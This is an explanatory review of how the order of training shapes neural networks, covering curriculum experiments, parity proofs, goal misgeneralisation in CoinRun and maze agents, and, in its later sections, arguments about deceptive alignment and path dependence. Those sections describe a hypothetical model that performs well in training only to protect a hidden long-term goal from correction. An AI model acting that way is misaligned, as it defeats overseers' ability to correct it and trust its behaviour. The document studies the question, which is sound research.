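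A pretrained encoder could hide the problems that early joint training is supposed to cause. It already produces useful features, so it can't end up as undeveloped as an encoder whose learning was held back by competition with another input stream. It could also make adding images late look safer, since only the language model has to adapt. Han and colleagues repeated some of their other experiments using raw pixels and found similar patterns, but their timing experiments used the pretrained encoder.

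Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Seeing*, trained models on text and images with no pretrained encoder. At each of six sizes, they trained one model with real images and another with blank padding in place of every image. Both models received the same text, including the captions, in the same order. Their losses on plain text never differed by more than about 0.13 percent, and their average scores on 15 language tests were also close. On text that accompanied images, the model trained with padding had a loss 3.4 percent higher at the smallest training budget and 8.1 percent higher at the largest.

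So learning from real images did not noticeably interfere with language in these models. Photographs did harm text performance in the Han experiment, but Han and colleagues trained their model to generate images, which takes up capacity, while Wu and colleagues trained theirs only to predict text. The padded model also used just as many tokens for image positions, so the comparison doesn't measure what a model loses by using those tokens for images instead of more text.

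The real images also improved results on some text-only tests. In the largest model, the most consistent gains were in working out locations, navigating and planning with symbols. Wu and colleagues did not train a model with images added late, so their work doesn't show whether these gains depend on adding them early.

### Which stream leads in learning from examples

In-context learning is a language model's ability to learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. Huang, Roth and colleagues found in *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026) that the order of training can determine which input stream this ability depends on.

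One study trained small transformers on artificial data. Each prompt contained eight examples, each with an item from the first stream, a matching item from the second, and a label. The model then had to label a new pair. A network can memorise the labels if the training data has only a few classes, but with thousands of classes it does better by finding a matching example in the prompt and copying its label.

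After training on 8,192 classes in one stream, the network needed only about 256 classes in the second to learn from examples that combined the two. It had already learned from the first stream how to find and copy a label, so it mainly had to learn how the second stream's items fitted into that process. An advantage of staging is therefore that the second stream can be much less varied.

When Huang and colleagues trained both streams together from random weights, the pattern reversed, and the variety of the second stream mattered more than that of the first. They attribute this to the second stream's position next to the label in every example, which made it easier to use. Joint training therefore didn't give the streams equal influence, and an incidental feature of the data determined which had more.

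The network trained in stages still learned to combine both streams, though the first remained more important. It labelled more than 96 percent of new pairs correctly with both streams present, 33.6 percent without the second, and 6.3 percent without the first.

Huang and colleagues also looked for the same process in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a vision-language model built on a text model. They identified the attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) that helped it find and copy labels from a prompt with images. Many of these heads also ranked highly in the original text model. Disabling the ten most important ones lowered accuracy from 74 to 56 percent, where guessing gives 50 percent. The test had only 50 questions, but the result suggests that the model reused a process it had learned from text. They did not compare this model with a similar one trained on images from the start,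 so it is unclear whether the order of training has the same effect at that scale.

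## Does the order of examples and tasks matter when the inputs stay the same?

The effect of a curriculum is easier to test than the effect of connection time, because an experimenter can give every learner the same examples and vary only their order. *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021) traces the first curriculum experiment to 1927, when researchers taught dogs a visual discrimination task with and without a curriculum.

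### Starting small with a grammar

In *Learning and development in neural networks*, Elman (1993) trained a small network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial language. The network was recurrent, meaning that it received its previous internal state along with each new word, which gave it a memory. The language had about two dozen words, verbs that had to agree with their nouns, and relative clauses, as in "boys who chase dogs see girls". To predict "see" rather than "sees", the network has to retain information about "boys" through the relative clause.

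When the network trained on the full language from the start, it failed even on its training sentences. It sometimes matched a main verb to its noun across several clauses, then failed to match a noun and verb that were close together.

Elman then divided the training into five phases of five epochs each. The first phase used 10,000 simple sentences, and the share of sentences with relative clauses rose to 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent in the later phases. This time the network learned the language and did well on new sentences.

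Children hear complex sentences from the beginning, but their memory changes as they grow. So in a second experiment, Elman gave the network the full language throughout but erased its internal state after every third or fourth word. The gap between erasures grew over the next three phases to six or seven words, and in the last phase he stopped erasing. The first phase had to last 12 epochs instead of five, but the final result was as good as in the first experiment.

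Elman explains both the same way. The full language mixes several regularities, some spread over many words, and a network can settle on a flawed solution that works often enough. Simple sentences let it learn to tell nouns from verbs and singular from plural. A short memory has a similar effect, because only simple sentences and fragments fit into it. Later learning builds on these distinctions.

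He also described how starting small can harm a network learning the exclusive-or of two bits. If the early training data leaves out the pattern with two ones (labelled 0), the other three patterns fit a simpler rule, "at least one of the bits is 1". The network usually learns that rule and cannot unlearn it when the missing pattern is added.

### The same grammar without the stages

In *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, Rohde and Plaut (1997) trained the same kind of network on similar languages and found that it learned without stages. One group of networks trained for 26 epochs on a corpus in which 75 percent of the sentences were complex. The other group spent the first 15 of its 26 epochs on simpler corpora. Starting with simpler corpora was never better in the main experiments, and it was worse overall.

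Their set-up differed from Elman's in several ways:

| | Elman | Rohde and Plaut |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | within ±0.001 | within ±1 |
| Learning rate | 0.1, later 0.06 | 0.004, later 0.0003 |
| Momentum (carrying over part of the previous step) | none | 0.9 |
| Outputs | separate scores | probabilities that add up to 1 |
| Error measure | squared error | divergence between probabilities |
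| Links in meaning between clauses | almost none | from none to complete |

The learning rates differ less than they appear to, because a momentum of 0.9 makes steps about ten times as large when the gradient is steady. But the starting weights differ by a factor of a thousand. In the linear theory, a network with tiny starting weights shows little progress for a long time, so Elman's first network may have needed more time or larger starting weights rather than simpler sentences.

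Rohde and Plaut tested this in part by returning to settings like Elman's, on a language without links in meaning. The networks did badly whether they began with the full language (squared error of 0.088) or started small (0.107), compared with an error of 0.0042 under the better settings. Elman's settings therefore explain much of why his first network failed, but not why starting small worked. Elman had repeated both results with several architectures and settings, and the disagreement remains unexplained.

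In some of Rohde and Plaut's languages, meaning limits which words can go together. For example, only dogs bark and only people walk dogs. These rules also hold between a noun and the clause that describes it, so remembering the noun reduces the network's prediction errors inside the clause, long before it reaches the main verb. The advantage of starting with the full language grew as more of the clauses obeyed such rules.

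They did find one case that favoured starting small. When every sentence in the final corpus was complex and its clauses were unrelated, without even agreement in number, which is not how natural language works, the staged networks had an error of 0.064, against 0.105 for networks trained on the full language from the start. But the networks that learned the full language were not perfect either, and did considerably worse on sentences with three or four clauses, which were rare in the training data.

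Rohde and Plaut (1999) found in *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* that limited memory was also unnecessary, and that it became a hindrance as the language grew more like English. They argue that a recurrent network learns relationships between neighbouring words first and longer ones later, without being given a curriculum. Similarly, a deep linear network learns strong features before weak ones.

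### Easy shapes and common words

In *Curriculum Learning*, Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009) gave the idea its name in machine learning, along with a formal definition. Let P(z) be the final distribution of training examples *z*. At each point λ between 0 and 1 in the curriculum, the learner receives examples from

Q_λ(z) ∝ W_λ(z)·P(z)

The weights W_λ(z) start high for easy examples and low for hard ones. They never fall as λ increases, and they all equal 1 at the end. The variety of the examples, measured by the entropy of Q_λ, must also increase. A curriculum in this sense adds hard examples without removing the easy ones. Elman's phases don't qualify because the last one had no simple sentences.

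One of their experiments used small grey images of rectangles, ellipses and triangles. The easy set contained only squares, circles and equilateral triangles. A network with three hidden layers trained first on the easy set, for up to 128 epochs, and then on the full range of shapes, for at most 256 epochs in total. Over 20 random starts, the longest easy phase gave the lowest error on new shapes.

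Bengio and colleagues also trained a network on the easy and hard shapes mixed together, a comparison that many studies of blurred-to-sharp training lack. This network did significantly worse than the best curriculum. They had chosen the learning rate and network size to suit training without a curriculum, which makes the result more convincing. They did not try the reverse order.

In a second experiment, a network learned to rank possible next words in Wikipedia text, given the preceding four. It first skipped every passage containing a word outside the 5,000 most common, then added 5,000 words with each pass until it reached 20,000. After about a billion updates, it overtook a network trained on the full vocabulary from the start. The average logarithm of the correct word's rank ended at 2.78 with the curriculum and 2.83 without it. If these are natural logarithms, the correct word moved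 from about 17th place to 16th. The difference is small but statistically significant. However, the curriculum also gave the network more practice with common words, which might have helped regardless of the order.

Bengio and colleagues suggest two reasons why a curriculum might help. It could lead gradient descent to a better solution, or it could keep the learner from wasting time on examples that are noisy or too hard. In a simple test of the noise explanation, they removed examples that fell on the wrong side of the ideal boundary between two classes. This lowered a linear classifier's error from 17.1 to 16.3 percent without changing the order of the examples, so an apparent benefit of a curriculum can come from leaving out bad data.

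### Thousands of orders for the same pictures

Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained more than 25,000 image classifiers to find out when order helps. They scored each image's difficulty by how reliably networks that had not trained on it classified it. The training set then grew on one of 180 schedules, which differed in how much data the network started with and how fast the rest was added.

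They compared three orders for adding the pictures: easy first, hard first (an anti-curriculum) and random. The random order is a control that separates the effect of ordering by difficulty from that of starting with a small set of data and enlarging it.

On two standard collections of small photographs, with ordinary training times, no order gave a statistically significant improvement over plain shuffled training. Many schedules beat the average shuffled run, but some of the hundreds tried would do so by chance. Wu and colleagues therefore also did 540 shuffled runs and compared the best schedules with the best of those. On one collection, the highest average accuracy came from adding pictures in random order.

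Easy-first training did help when training was short. In the main experiments, the networks trained for 35,200 steps, or about 100 passes through the data. With half as many steps, a curriculum still made no difference. Easy-first training helped at 1,760 steps (about five passes) and helped more at 352 (a single pass), while hard-first training did not help. At 352 steps, adding pictures to the training set in random order also beat shuffled training, so part of the benefit came from repeating a smaller set of pictures.

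A curriculum also helped by a large margin when the researchers scrambled 20 to 80 percent of the labels. But at 20 and 60 percent, the best schedules never used the mislabelled pictures, so they were filtering the data rather than ordering it. On photographs of food, a curriculum similarly gave no benefit with normal training and some benefit with short training or with noisy labels from the web.

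The networks also learned the pictures in a fairly consistent order even when the data was shuffled, much as Rohde and Plaut had argued happens with language. Easy-first training hardly changed that order. A curriculum may often be redundant because networks trained by gradient descent already learn the easy examples first.

These results cover one kind of task, and the difficulty scores stayed fixed during training. *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* reaches a similar conclusion mathematically for one setting, where a curriculum gives no benefit under standard training.

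### Ordering text for a language model

Language-model pretraining seems well suited to a curriculum, because the model sees most of its data only a few times and much of that data is noisy. Wu and colleagues describe curricula as standard practice for large text models, citing GPT-3 and T5. But their evidence is that both models were trained more heavily on some sources of text than on others. A fully shuffled data set can have the same imbalance, so this doesn't show that the examples were presented in a particular order.

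The blog post *Curriculum Learning* describes a 2026 experiment in which Elgaar and colleagues pretrained language models with three curricula, based on the age at which people learn a word, how common the word is, and how varied the verbs are. The word-frequency curriculum is close to what Bengio and colleagues did with Wikipedia, so it is again unclear whether common words gain from coming first or just from extra practice. Training on a growing data set in random order, as Wu and colleagues did, would help to answer this.

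The falling learning rate complicates this question, as it does for images added late. With an easy-first order, the model trains on the hardest text when the learning rate is lowest, and a curriculum could fail for that reason alone.

The 2026 image-timing experiments offer some evidence about order at a larger scale. In the scaling law that Liew and colleagues fitted, the order of text and captions mattered mainly because it determined what the model saw last. This suggests that reordering text alone would have modest effects, although sorting text by difficulty is a different intervention.

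### A problem where order provably helps

The clearest proofs that order can matter concern parity. A learner sees strings of *d* bits, each labeled by whether the number of ones among *k* of those bits is odd or even. It isn't told which *k* bits determine the label.

Suppose the hidden set consists of bits A, B and C, and bit D is irrelevant. If every bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, knowing A doesn't help predict the label, because B + C is odd half the time whatever A is. Now suppose each bit is 1 only 10 percent of the time. B + C is then odd with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18 percent, so the label is odd 18 percent of the time when A is 0 and 82 percent of the time when A is 1.

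| What we know | Label is odd, if half the bits are ones | Label is odd, if a tenth of the bits are ones |
|---|---|---|
| A is 0 | 50% | 18% |
| A is 1 | 50% | 82% |
| D is 0 | 50% | 24.4% |
| D is 1 | 50% | 24.4% |

With biased bits, A stands out from D immediately. To see what this means for gradient descent, write each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1, so that the label is the product of the hidden bits. Let μ be the average value of a bit. The covariance between the label and a single bit is then

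relevant bit: μ^(k − 1) − μ^(k + 1)
irrelevant bit: 0

In the example, μ is 0.8 and *k* is 3, so the covariance is 0.64 − 0.41, or about 0.23. This covariance is what first moves a weight in the right direction. With uniform bits, μ is 0, so the covariance is 0 too. Pairs of bits give no signal under uniform inputs either. *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (Cornacchia and Mossel, 2023) explains that a parity of *k* bits is then uncorrelated with any function of fewer than *k* bits, so a guess that gets most of the hidden set right looks no better than one that is entirely wrong. For 5 hidden bits out of 100, there are about 75 million possible sets.

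The problem is hard for gradient descent, but ordinary algebra (Gaussian elimination) can find the hidden set efficiently from about *d* examples.

Cornacchia and Mossel found that networks trained only on biased strings reached zero training loss but still made errors on uniform ones. If each of 100 bits has a 10% chance of being a one, almost every string has around 10 ones, and the network never learns to handle the 50 or so in a typical uniform string. As in the exclusive-or problem, the early data fit more than one rule. But the network can still learn which bits matter from the biased strings, then learn the rest from uniform strings in a second phase.

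They proved that, for any even *k*, this two-phase curriculum works for a two-layer network trained by ordinary gradient descent on batches of examples. The number of steps grows as a fixed power of *d* that doesn't depend on *k*. But earlier proofs show that on uniform inputs alone, a gradient learner with limited precision needs computation that grows roughly as *d* to a power proportional to *k*.

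### What the proof holds fixed

The Cornacchia and Mossel comparison changes the data as well as the order, since the learner without a curriculum never sees biased strings. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) removes this difference by giving both learners the same mixture, in which a small fraction ρ of the strings are sparse (few ones) and the rest are uniformly random. One learner starts with the sparse strings and then trains on the full mixture, while the other gets shuffled data throughout.

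For a fixed *k* of at least 6 and ρ below about 1/d⁴, they prove the following, leaving aside logarithmic factors:

- With sparse strings first, a two-layer network with about *d* weights learns the parity in about *d* steps.
- With shuffled data, no fully connected network of similar size can learn it in fewer than about *d*² steps, however many layers it has and whatever its loss or learning-rate schedule.

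The second result applies to gradient descent with a little random noise added to each step and a cap on the size of the gradients. Nobody has a proof for gradient descent without the noise, although Abbe and colleagues don't expect it to do better on normal networks. The curriculum result also relies on a special loss and on training the first layer before the second.

The theorem assumes extreme conditions. In the shuffled case, each step has to average over at least about 1/ρ² examples, which comes to 10¹⁶ for d = 100 bits and ρ = 1/d⁴. The result shows that order can matter in principle, but it is weak evidence about any network that someone could train.

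In more practical experiments, Abbe and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers to learn the parity of 5 bits out of 100, training all layers at once by ordinary gradient descent. The sparse strings contained one 1 on average, so the label almost directly revealed whether that bit was one of the 5. When sparse strings made up 1 percent of the data, starting with them greatly reduced the number of examples the network needed. The reduction shrank when the share was larger or smaller. When half the strings were sparse, starting with them increased the number of training steps, presumably because the shuffled data already gave a strong enough signal.

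The network could learn this parity even from uniform strings when given a million examples, so the curriculum made learning more efficient but was not essential. Its advantage tended to grow with *k*. It was less useful for labels that combined several parities, where it mostly helped the network learn the parity with the fewest bits. In one such case, it hardly helped.

Cornacchia and Mossel also constructed labels for which such curricula provably fail. The label is the parity of one set of bits when a string has few ones, and of a completely different set when it has many. Training on sparse strings teaches the network about the wrong bits. For any fixed number of phases, there is a function of this type that a network trained by noisy gradient descent can't learn in a reasonable number of steps. Cornacchia and Mossel suspect that a gradual shift from sparse to uniform strings might work.

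*Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) reviews these and related proofs and concludes that they all depend on specially designed data, unusual architectures or non-standard training. It also mentions a 2024 result on a problem similar to exclusive-or, where a curriculum helped less when the network had more weights than necessary. If that holds more widely, ordering the data helps large networks less.

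Like order, intermediate steps can make parity easier to learn. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) proves that learners using a reasonable number of slightly inexact gradients cannot learn parity if they produce the answer directly, but that transformers can learn it efficiently if they write out intermediate steps, which turn a long parity into a chain of two-bit problems. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) uses a related method, giving the learner part of the solution. Researchers conjecture that a typical network needs on the order of d^(k − 1) steps to learn a parity of *k* bits. Revealing one bit of a three-bit parity leaves a two-bit parity, which would reduce the number of steps from about *d*² to about *d*.

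### Training one layer at a time

Abbe and colleagues train their layers separately to simplify the proof, but for a few years researchers thought deep networks needed something similar. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2009 that no good method existed for training deep, fully connected networks before 2006, when Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues introduced layer-by-layer pretraining. The first layer learned to model the input without labels, the second learned to model the first layer's output, and so on up the network. Engineers then trained the whole network on the labelled task.

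At the time, pretraining seemed to work much like a curriculum. Bengio and colleagues suggested that the first layer might learn simple concepts and later layers more abstract ones. They cited evidence that gradient descent almost never found the good solutions from random starting weights, and that pretraining improved results on new data more than on the training data.

Part of the difficulty came from the starting weights and the choice of units. The sigmoid units then in common use have a slope of at most 1/4, so unless the weights are large enough to compensate, the gradient shrinks to a quarter of its size or less at each layer it passes back through. Five layers can reduce it to about a thousandth, which leaves the first layers with almost nothing to learn from. ReLU units have a slope of 1 for positive inputs, and engineers learned to scale the random starting weights so that signals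 stay about the same size from layer to layer. With these changes, supervised training could start from random weights and train all the layers of a deep network together, without the layer-by-layer stage.

Pretraining survived in another form. Today's language models still go through it, but all their layers learn at the same time.

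## Why might the order of learning shape an agent's goals?

Two systems can do equally well in training and still pursue different things afterwards. Here, a goal is what a system pursues, or which of two things it prefers, in a new situation where aims that fitted its training equally well now conflict. A value is a broader preference of the same kind. Neither word implies that the system has feelings or could state its aims.

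In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) make this precise for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. They watch the agent's path τ through an unfamiliar environment and ask whether the path looks more like the pursuit of some reward than like the output of a policy with no aim. If it does, they estimate which reward *R* the agent is pursuing:

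p(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) · p(R)

The most probable goal is the one that best explains the path, allowing for how plausible each goal was beforehand. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues something other than the reward its designers intended.

### The coin at the right-hand end

Their best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earns a reward. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah and colleagues, 2022) replicated the result.

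Counting coins is a poor measure of this goal, because an agent can pick one up by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for one that moved and jumped to the right at random. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

A toy model shows how the order of learning could produce such an agent. Suppose it estimates the reward for a route as a·x + b·z, where *x* is 1 if the route leads to the right-hand end and *z* is 1 if it leads to the coin. In training both are always 1, and so is the reward. As with the streams in the clip-labelling network, both weights learn from the same error:

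Δa = Δb = η(1 − a − b)

If both weights start at zero, both stop at 0.5. But suppose the agent learns to head right before it can recognise a coin, so that *a* has already reached 0.9. The remaining error is only 0.1, and the weights end at 0.95 and 0.05. If the coin then appears on the left, the agent values the right-hand end 19 times as much as the coin. More training of the same kind doesn't change the weights, because the error is already zero.

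This parallel with competing streams is an inference. Langosco and colleagues suggest that "go right" was easier to learn, but their experiment doesn't vary which aim the agent learned first. The agent also sees the coin and the wall through the same pixels, so they are features of one stream, without separate encoders. And the agent might have gone right even if it had learned about coins first, because a direction is simpler to represent than an object.

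The parallel also depends on the two aims being indistinguishable in training. Putting the coin in a random place in 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Shah and colleagues found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20 percent of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. If 2 percent of examples in the toy model show the right-hand end with no coin and no reward, the only perfect fit is a = 0 and b = 1, whatever the agent learned first. The agent reaches that fit about 200 times more slowly than it first learned to expect a reward, so an early mistake could last a long time without being permanent.

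### One goal after another

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested the effect of goal order directly. They trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Twelve agents had one goal, and 96 had a second goal after the first, with 3 million training steps for each. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects in new mazes, with 100 attempts per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

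The agents' choices were fairly consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young fitted a score for every object using three quarters of the pairs, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right about 90 percent of the time, although training had never required the agents to choose between two rewarded objects.

Agents often kept their goals from the first stage after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still sought out blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the first also interfered with learning the second. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. In some such cases, performance didn't drop when the goal changed, because the agent was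 already seeking a feature of the new goal.

Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training adjusts those values until the goal object's value reaches a target. In a simplified version, every feature's value starts at zero and changes at the same speed, and the target is 1. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond 0.5 each. When training moves to a red cross, the object is already worth 0.5 because it is red, so red and cross gain only 0.25 each.

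| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Alternating between them many times | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The order determines whether the agent prefers diamonds or crosses, but repeated alternation removes the effect. If the goals share no features, the order makes no difference in this version. In the experiment, too, strong order effects appeared only when the goals shared a feature.

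Overall, order explained little of the variation in what the agents preferred. The full model's average prediction error was 0.1513, and a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, at 0.1534. Ignoring the first stage raised the error to 0.2041, so the agents' preferences depended much more on which goals they had ever pursued than on which came first. Brown and Young trained each agent from only one random seed, so some of the differences between individual agents could be due to chance.

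The agents also had biases that did not come from the order of their goals. Shape usually influenced them more than colour, and crosses had the strongest influence. Langosco and colleagues found that colour mattered more in another maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time.

### High and low path dependence

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) describes two extremes for how training might work. With high path dependence, the finished model depends strongly on what it learned early, and small changes to training can lead to different results. Early circuits survive, so you can learn a lot about the final model by checking it halfway through training. With low path dependence, similar training runs produce similar models, and better circuits replace the early ones.

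Three diagrams illustrate this. In one, a network ends up the same whether it learns feature A before B or B before A.

In another case, A leads to a later feature C, and B leads to D. C and D exclude each other, so whichever of A and B comes first determines the outcome. The network might be able to move from one end state to the other, but training stops before it does. If C goes with accepting correction and D with deceiving the trainers, an engineer who finds C late in training has good reason to expect a safe model.

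The last diagram begins with the same fork, but a new feature E then appears and destroys both C and D, so the engineer who found C would have been reassured too soon.

High path dependence would make early tests and early interventions more useful. It would also make one laboratory's safe model harder for another to copy, since a small difference in procedure could change the result.

Hebbar and Hubinger suspect that these properties go together but say they have no proof. The coin agents show why it's worth considering them separately. Langosco and colleagues got the same behaviour from several random seeds, which looks like low path dependence. But if every run learns to go right first, that could be why every run fails to learn about coins. Agreement between seeds shows that the usual path reliably leads to the same behaviour. To find out whether the path matters, an experimenter has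 to change it.

### If a model understands its training before it has the right goal

The order of learning is central to Evan Hubinger's argument in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the transcript of a talk. A deceptively aligned model behaves well during training only to protect a different goal that it can pursue later. Hubinger assumes that training is varied enough that a model can do well only if it understands what its trainers want. That rules out simple mistakes like the coin agent's, but a model could understand the intended goal without sharing it.

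Early in training, the model picks up proxies, which are rough goals that usually earn a reward. If further training completely corrects these proxies before the model understands that it is being trained, deception would earn no extra reward once the model does understand. Gradient descent would then not push the model toward deception, and the corrected goal would be stable.

Hubinger thinks this order is unlikely for a complicated goal. Improving a proxy and improving the model's knowledge of the world both have diminishing returns, so training should improve both at once. Most early gains probably come from knowledge. The model would then understand its training while its proxies were still flawed, and it wouldn't use everything it knew about what the trainers want when choosing its actions.

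One of two ways gradient descent could close that gap is by replacing the proxies with a pointer to the model's own understanding of what the trainers want. Hubinger compares this to a duckling that has no built-in picture of its mother and follows the first thing it sees. That rule is simple, but it fails if the duckling sees a person first. Similarly, a model whose pointer is slightly wrong earns less reward.

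Alternatively, gradient descent could leave the proxies in place and make them long-term. A model whose goal is to collect coins for years to come has a reason to do whatever its trainers reward now, so that they don't change that goal. Hubinger considers this the shorter path, because the model can work out what the trainers reward. Its performance would then no longer depend on which long-term goal it had, so further training would do little to correct that goal.

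David Wheaton, another writer on AI safety, also treats order as decisive but is more optimistic. He expects pretraining on text to teach a model what it means to follow directions and respect ethical limits before it has long-term goals or knows its own situation. Fine-tuning then only has to direct the model towards concepts it already has. If the model learns a flawed proxy goal anyway, he thinks trainers have time to correct it before the model's goals become long-term enough to make deception worthwhile.

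Wheaton also disputes the step in which proxies become long-term. Gradient descent follows small improvements, but making a short-term goal slightly longer-term doesn't make deception useful, and it may distract the model from immediate reward. Unless the goal already extends past the end of training, gradient descent has no small improvement to follow.

In both accounts, the model can learn a great deal before it has the intended goal. They differ on whether training can more easily redirect a proxy or extend it, and the order of events doesn't settle that. Wheaton's case is strongest for a model that learns from text and then practises short tasks. It is weaker if developers reward success over long periods from early on, or if there is little relevant data for pretraining, as Wheaton acknowledges may be true of robots.

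Hubinger proposed a test in *Sticky goals* (2022). An agent would first learn to build diamond houses in the game Minecraft, then train only to collect diamonds while locked out of the building area. If the agent went back to building houses when it had the chance, its first goal would have survived as the reason for collecting diamonds. One commenter offered to bet 10 to 1 that the agent mostly wouldn't go back to building. Another expected the test to fail because such an agent would be too poor at planning to collect diamonds as a means of building houses.

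The persistent preferences in Brown and Young's mazes are some evidence that goals can survive later training. But those agents could keep an old preference without losing reward, since the old object was usually absent while they trained on the new one. Keeping it didn't require them to understand their training or hide anything.

### Early rewards that steer later experience

Shard theory gives another reason to expect early learning to matter. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, summarises the idea, which comes from Quintin Pope and Alex Turner. They propose that a person's values are learned influences on decisions, called shards, each active in certain situations. If a friend's smile feels rewarding, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend.

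Udell's overview, *Shard Theory*, explains how an early shard can grow stronger. A baby that has enjoyed a red lollipop becomes more likely to reach for red discs. Reaching gets it more lollipops, and each one strengthens the habit. If crying also brings a lollipop within reach, the baby learns to cry. The reaching shard has then helped to create the experiences that built the crying shard.

A reinforcement learner's actions partly determine its training data, whereas in ordinary supervised learning the network's answers don't affect which example comes next. Suppose an agent has learned to turn right 99 times out of 100, and turning left would now bring more reward. It would learn from turning left about once per hundred attempts, whereas an agent with no preference would do so about fifty times. Making the agent explore more would weaken this effect, even if its first experiences stayed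 the same.

People can also avoid experiences that they expect to change them. Someone may refuse a drug because they expect it to be intensely rewarding and don't want it to change what they value. Similarly, values formed early could lead an agent to avoid experiences that would change those values, which the coin agent's habit of going right can't do.

*Shard theory is it true for humans* (2024) compares the theory with research on learning. It finds that the theory resembles conditioning but objects that it leaves out top-down influences, which may make value learning less tied to particular situations. For example, a person might stop enjoying a food after learning how it is made, without having a bad experience eating it. If values often change this way, they depend less on which rewards came first.

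### Imprinting and what can be undone

Filial imprinting is the clearest biological case of early experience setting a goal. A chick or duckling follows whatever object it sees just after hatching, usually its mother. Baran lists four features of imprinting: it can happen only during a limited period, it is irreversible, the animal learns the characteristics of an individual or a species, and this learning may happen long before the behaviour it affects. In sexual imprinting, for example, early experience shapes the choice of a mate in adulthood.

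This definition includes "irreversible", so it doesn't show that every early social preference is permanent. Other social sensitive periods are defined less strictly. How much a mother rat licks and grooms her pups affects how they respond to stress as adults and how they treat their own young. This influence lasts, but a later change in circumstances might still reverse it, as paired lights and sounds did for the cats raised in masking noise.

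Whether an early experience creates a preference can also depend on the animal's state at the time. Baran describes an experiment in which rat pups smelled an artificial odour and could later suckle from nipples coated with it. They preferred those nipples only if they had been stroked or injected with amphetamine, a stimulant, while they smelled the odour. In zebra finches, altering a family of hormones early in life changes how the birds attach to their parents, how sociable the adult males are and how the birds learn to sing.

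### How much is innate?

Steven Byrnes doubts that retinal waves amount to pretraining, but he thinks innate circuits play a large role in motivation. He estimates that more than 90 percent of the human brain, including the cortex, learns from scratch within a lifetime. The rest, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, contains inborn reactions and supplies signals that train the other parts. For example, a mouse has a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to another that makes the mouse run away.

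Byrnes imagines a bird that hatches knowing whether a song sounds good but not how to sing one. It learns by trial and error, using its inborn sense of good song to score each attempt. Two such birds could practise the notes in different orders and end up with similar songs, because both keep correcting their singing by the same inborn standard.

Built-in rewards limit how much the order of learning alone can shape an agent's goals. Hunger and pain continue to influence people's goals even when their childhoods were very different. Rewards also change with age for reasons that have little to do with earlier learning, as when sex drive increases at puberty. A goal that appears in adolescence may therefore reflect a new reward rather than anything that happened in infancy.

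But an inborn system for scoring outcomes doesn't determine every preference. A duckling may hatch with a strong tendency to follow something, and early experience determines what. When several outcomes score equally well, the scores can't correct a preference for one of them. The same is true of the artificial agents. The reward in CoinRun never changed, but while the coin was always at the right-hand end, the reward couldn't teach the agent to prefer the coin to that end.

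### The case that order hardly matters

Much of the evidence favours low path dependence. Hubinger points to grokking, in which a network learning arithmetic produces a jumble of partial solutions for a long time and then finds the exact method. It ends up with the same algorithm whatever it learned along the way. Hubinger also cites work by Mingard and colleagues, who compared networks trained by gradient descent with networks whose weights were drawn at random and which were kept only if they happened to do well. A given solution was about as likely under either method, so the path that gradient descent took seemed to have little effect on the result.

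Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, describe a theory in which data and simplicity select the solution. After *n* examples, each candidate has a cost of approximately

n·ℓ + λ·log n

Here ℓ is a candidate's average loss and λ measures its complexity. The candidate with the lowest value of the formula is the most probable. Suppose a simple, unintended solution has a loss 0.01 higher than the intended one, but a λ 10 lower. The simple solution is then more probable up to about 9,100 examples, and the intended one is more probable after that. If both fit the data equally well, as in CoinRun, the simpler one remains more probable however long training continues. The order of the examples doesn't appear in the formula.

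The theory describes ideal Bayesian learning, and gradient descent doesn't always find the solution that Bayesian learning favours. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues say the theory has still been a useful guide to how structure develops in real networks.

Training could still favour deception even if path dependence were low. Hubinger argues that if training just selects for simplicity, a deceptive model has an advantage because it can have almost any long-term goal, whereas an honest one has to encode the intended goal or a reliable pointer to it. But a deceptive model has to do more computation, which is a disadvantage if training favours speed.

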